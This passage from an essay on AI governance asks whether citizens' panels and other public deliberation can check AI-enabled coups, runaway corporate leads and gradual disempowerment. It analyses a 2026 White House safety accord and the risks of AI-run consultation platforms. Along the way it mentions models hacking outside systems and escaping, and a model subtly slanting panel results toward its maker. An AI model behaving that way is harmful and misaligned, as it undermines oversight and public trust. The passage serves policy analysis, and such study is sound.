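Power can also concentrate legally, if one company or state gets far ahead of the others in AI. Suppose the leader's AI systems do twice as much useful work as its rival's. If both double their output every six months, the leader will stay at twice its rival's output. But if the leader's AI speeds up its own research so that its output doubles every four months, while the rival's still doubles every six, the leader will do eight times as much as its rival after two years. It could then outbid the rival for chips and staff, and governments might come to depend on it.

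No company has such a lead yet, but the leading ones are already very rich. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of over $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that requires neither a plot nor a single winner. They argue that people influence institutions deliberately, when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also because institutions that depend on people have to look after them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent.

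If AI does most of the work, institutions will depend on people much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. People might still vote, and might even be richer, while having less and less influence over what happens.

This is a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, notes that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a company can interrupt part of its own work, but a pause long enough to change the forecast would require rivals to stop too.

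### The hopeful argument

The argument that deliberation can prevent all this has four premises.

1. Deliberation reveals objections that many people share.
2. Publishing the result lets people know that others share their objections.
3. The result makes a decision seem more legitimate if participants support it, and less legitimate if they reject it.
4. People and institutions can then act together against someone who needs their cooperation.

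Suppose a minister unlawfully orders 100 officials to collect private information about an AI company's critics. Eighty of them object, but each will refuse only if they expect at least 60 others to refuse, because anyone who refuses alone will be sacked. If they all guess that about 30 colleagues object, nobody refuses. If a count they trust shows that 80 object, and they know everyone else has seen it, all 80 may refuse, even though nobody's opinion of the order has changed.

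If the work needs 50 people and only 20 are willing, the minister can't go ahead. But if AI does most of the work and the minister needs only ten people, the minister can go ahead despite the refusals.

### Where the argument fails

The table applies each premise to the three routes.

| Premise | Seizure by a small group | A runaway lead | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation reveals shared objections | Only to seizures in general, because the plot is secret | Yes, to conduct that people can see | Often not, because each step may look like an improvement |
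| People learn that others object | Yes, if the process takes place before the seizure | Yes, unless the leader controls the channels | Yes, though AI increasingly selects what people see |
| The result affects legitimacy | It may influence soldiers and officials | It may influence legislators, staff and customers | It matters less as institutions depend less on people |
| People can act together against someone who needs them | Not once AI can do the work of enforcement | Yes, while the leader needs permits, staff or customers | Less each year |

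Participants can't object to something they haven't been told about. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If a panel had reviewed the company's controls during those months without seeing the warnings, it could have approved those controls even after a fair and careful discussion.

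A law could give a panel the right to demand documents and could protect employees who speak to it. If the documents contain a security flaw or a military secret, a few members might have to read them in private. This would let the panel use the information, but those members couldn't fully explain their conclusions, and the public would have to trust them.

A panel can recommend precautions against a coup, but it can't discover one by discussing AI policy. For example, it could recommend that military AI systems refuse unlawful orders, and that the legislature's experts have access to the same capabilities as the president's staff. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest measures of both kinds. A panel could help legislators overcome a president's opposition to such precautions, but engineers and inspectors would still have to check that the systems comply.

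Gradual disempowerment is hard to object to because each step may bring benefits. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with lower crime, less low-level corruption and more efficient services, but in which citizens have less influence. Suppose a government automates 20 services, and each step cuts the number of decisions that officials make by a tenth. After the last step, officials make only 12 per cent as many decisions as they did at the start. A convener who asked a separate panel about each service could get 20 well-informed approvals for a result that nobody would have approved as a whole.

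Conveners could deal with this by also asking one panel each year how much of the government's work people should control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how effectively democratic processes influence outcomes. Conveners could use the sealed drafts described earlier to measure this. If panels change a regulator's plans less each year, the public is probably losing influence, even if officials still thank the panels.

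Kulveit and colleagues call for faster, more representative and more robust democratic processes, but they doubt that giving citizens more control over the state would be enough. If AI systems shape what people read and believe, giving citizens more control also makes the state more exposed to whatever those systems promote. A mini-public offers some protection that a referendum doesn't, because its members must hear opposing evidence. But a few days of balanced evidence might not outweigh a year of conversations with an AI companion whose maker has an interest in the result.

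A ruler can also stage a vote or deliberation to look legitimate. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte seized power in France in December 1851, then held a plebiscite and officially won about 92 per cent of the vote. Someone who seized power with AI could claim the support of a million-person deliberation and publish a fluent summary of it. The result should carry little weight if the ruler chose the question and the operator, or if participants had reason to fear saying no.

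A panel also cannot use force. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Enough legislators got into the building to vote against martial law within about three hours, and many soldiers held back. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. Even a fourteen-day process would have been too slow to help that night. Earlier public agreement that a president must never do this might have made soldiers more reluctant to follow his orders, but it would not affect armed drones programmed to obey him.

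The argument works best against a company that is ahead but still needs other people. It needs electricity, planning permission, customers and, for now, engineers who can leave. A panel's objection can help a legislature refuse a permit or encourage customers to switch. Citizens of other countries have much less influence over a state that is far ahead. Its own citizens can demand restraint, but their government can answer that a rival would overtake it if it held back.

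Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's role to be mostly stopgaps, since companies and countries that ignore the limits may gain an advantage. A stopgap could still be valuable if a panel recommends it while people have enough influence to get lasting legal powers in return.

### What a public process could have done about the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor its most capable models, employ a team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

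The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

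Companies should make sure that their models don't break into other systems, and these controls could help prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face. But the controls do little to prevent power from concentrating. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes the aim as ensuring that models operate as intended, and an AI workforce built to obey one executive or one president would meet that aim.

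The public could have raised this problem at several points.

| Point in the process | What a panel could have tried to change | Legal power that could have backed it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026: officials discuss rules with AI companies | Whether the rules are public | Congress can require officials to publish them |
| September 29: the accord is signed | Whether it limits how presidents and executives use AI | Congress can pass a law; nobody can force the signatories to add a promise |
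| By December 31: companies hire auditors | Who chooses the auditor and what it publishes | Congress can regulate audits; the government can attach conditions to its purchases |
| By January 31, 2027: companies set minimum standards | What counts as a failure and what happens next | The same powers |
| Later: legislators consider binding rules | Which promises become legal duties | Congress |

The August meeting included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy. They may have had commercial reasons, but the secrecy also kept the public from deliberating about the rules, because people couldn't read them.

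Choosing a voluntary agreement also removed a chance for the public to take part. When an American agency makes a binding rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider comments. The president and six companies can make a voluntary agreement without doing either. An agreement reached this way is at level 0 on the Democracy Levels scale.

The period after the signing was long enough to consult people. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire auditors and form internal teams by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31 and said they would aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. The end of December was 93 days after the signing, enough time to run the fourteen-day plan six times.

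A panel could have spent those days on how to choose the auditor. Suppose there are five auditors, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw. An auditor drawn by lot has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. A company that can find out beforehand which auditors would miss the flaw has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one to hire. The panel might therefore have recommended drawing auditors by lot from an approved list and publishing their main findings.

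It would also have needed expert help, because "hire an independent auditor" doesn't specify what the auditor should test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a related problem in an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules, whose audits and conditions on government purchases depend on other steps that the blueprint doesn't spell out.

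The biggest obstacle was the lack of a convener with both the power and the wish to act on a panel's recommendations. The president controls much of the government's purchasing, but had chosen to let the companies police themselves. Congress could have convened a panel, required the companies to respond to it publicly and written its recommendations into law. A committee of Congress can also summon witnesses and documents if enough of its members agree. A charity could have organised the same 200-person panel, but the companies could have ignored it.

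Existing law may help a little. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor. But a company that admitted missing the deadline would probably face little risk under that law.

Oversight has since moved closer to the president. By October 4, Trump had put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). An intelligence chief can see facts that no citizens' panel could, which may help the government supervise the companies. But all three officials work for the president, so they can't provide an independent check on how he uses the technology.

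### How the tools can concentrate power

A system for consulting the public can give power to whoever runs it. The operator controls the platform, writes the instructions for its AI models and can decide whose comments others see first. An AI company whose model the operator uses can also influence the result without running the platform.

Suppose governments use one company's model to help with 500 decisions about AI. Without any slant, support for the option the company prefers would be spread evenly between 40 and 60 per cent. If the model adds two percentage points to that support, about 50 decisions change, all in the company's favour. Nobody would notice a two-point shift in a single panel of 200 people, where the margin of error is about 7 points.

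If half the processes used a model with the opposite slant, about 50 decisions would still change, but 25 would go each way. Using several models can prevent errors from all benefiting the same company, even if it doesn't make individual decisions more accurate.

Dependence on a few providers is also a practical problem. A provider can raise its prices, change a model halfway through a process or withdraw it. This matters most when a panel is considering rules for the provider itself.

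| Danger | Safeguard | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The convener or an AI company influences the operator | An independent operator | The operator still needs money, and probably a model from one of a few companies |
| The operator secretly changes instructions or results | Open code and data | Published code may differ from the code the operator ran, and published data may identify participants |
| One model slants many decisions or becomes unavailable | Several models from different companies | Models trained on similar material may share the same slant |
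| The process produces an unfair result | A right of appeal | Well-funded companies can use appeals to cause delay |

To make an operator independent, a parliament could fund it for a fixed term of several years, so that a minister couldn't cut its budget after an awkward result. A board with members from opposing parties and civic groups could appoint the operator's director. Neither arrangement would help much if the governing party controlled parliament and treated the operator as an opponent.

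Open code is most useful if outsiders can reproduce the result. Before the analysis begins, the operator would publish the code, the instructions to the models and a digital fingerprint of the participants' contributions. A fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if even one word of the file changes. After the vote, independent auditors could check that the operator had analysed the same file, without publishing anyone's private comments.

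They would also need the same version of the model. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can change it without publishing the details, so the operator should be able to download and keep at least one of the models. This model may be weaker than the best commercial ones. The operator could compare the models' results and ask people to examine any important differences.

The appeals process has to fit the timetable. For the restart panel, any 20 of the 200 participants could appeal within a day of the draft report. An outside body would have two days to decide whether the operator had broken the rules, and could order a new summary or another vote. It shouldn't overturn a result just because it prefers a different policy. The regulator would have to start the process a few days earlier or accept a longer one. The company could still challenge the regulator's final decision in court.

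AI could also help people who want to coordinate outside official processes. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes tools meant to help society handle rapid AI progress. One would quickly find points of agreement in a group. Another would negotiate on each party's behalf using confidential information, and a third would introduce people who could usefully work together.

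Forethought also proposes "structured transparency", which would let the public hold institutions to account without seeing all their sensitive data. This could help when a panel's decision depends on secret facts. For example, an AI auditor could read an AI company's internal records in a secure setting and tell the restart panel whether staff had warned about the escape, without revealing how the models escaped. The panel would still have to trust that the company had supplied every record and that nobody had tampered with the auditor.

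Even people who want such tools built accept that companies could use them to collude and that a small group could use them to plan a coup. Tools for finding agreement probably help large groups more, because small groups can already talk. Ten plotters form only 45 pairs, while 10,000 citizens form about 50 million. But confidential negotiation and monitoring could be especially useful to plotters, whose biggest problem is that they can't trust each other.

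An operator could reduce this danger by giving everyone tools for open discussion, while requiring stronger checks before groups can use tools for secret negotiation. This won't stop plotters who have the skill to run their own copy of an AI model, so investigators with legal powers will still have to look for them.

### Elections, courts, antitrust law and unions

Older checks on power include a way to make someone comply, which deliberation usually lacks. But they also have weaknesses that deliberation could help with.

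| Check | What it can do | Main weakness | What deliberation can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Remove a government | They are infrequent and cover many issues at once | A considered public view on one issue |
| Courts | Order a government or company to obey the law | There may be no suitable law, or officials may ignore the order | Support for new laws and for obeying them |
| Antitrust law | Block mergers and break up companies | Cases are slow, and a large lead may be legal | A public view on how much power one company should have |
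| Unions | Organise a strike | AI may replace the strikers | Demands that workers and the public share |

An election gives politicians a reason to care what people think, but the result rarely shows what voters want on a particular subject. Someone who votes for a party because of its tax policy may dislike its plans for AI. A mini-public could tell the government which safeguards people want and why, and journalists could ask candidates whether they would adopt them. A government that didn't face an election would risk much less by rejecting the advice.

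Kulveit and colleagues warn that elections could continue but have less effect, because politicians rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws. Deliberation may help voters question that advice, but it won't restore voters' influence if politicians can no longer understand or change the systems that carry out their decisions.

Courts are particularly useful because they can enforce a panel's rights. If a law requires the regulator to answer the restart panel by day 14, a judge can order the regulator to comply. A court can also stop a popular proposal from violating an unpopular group's rights. A panel of 200 people shouldn't decide whether a particular executive has committed a crime, since the executive needs rules of evidence, a lawyer and a chance to appeal. The panel could help legislators define the crime beforehand.

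Antitrust law is the most direct way to deal with a company that has too much power over a market, but it is slow. The American government sued Google in October 2020 for illegally maintaining a monopoly in internet search, and a judge ruled in the government's favor in August 2024. In nearly four years, a company with a lead in AI could train several generations of models. American law also allows a company to become dominant by making a better product, so the government may have no case against an AI company that does so.

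A panel could consider whether that rule is still adequate when the product gives its owner political power. It might recommend limiting how much of a country's computing power one company may control. But breaking up a leading company could turn one careful developer into several that race each other, so the panel would need to hear from people who fear such a race as well as people who fear a monopoly.

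At meetings under the White House accord, rival companies may need to share information to agree on good safety standards, but they could also write standards that only large companies can afford to meet. Members of a public panel could attend and publish a report on who benefits from each proposed rule. They would be more likely to ask awkward questions if the companies didn't select them.

Unions can stop work when an employer refuses to listen, which no mini-public can do. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose influence as employers gain AI alternatives to workers. Engineers at AI companies are still hard to replace, so they may have more power now than they will in a few years. They could use it to demand legal protection for staff who report dangers and a right for a citizens' panel to question the company's auditor. Both rights would still be useful after the company could run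 its training without those engineers.
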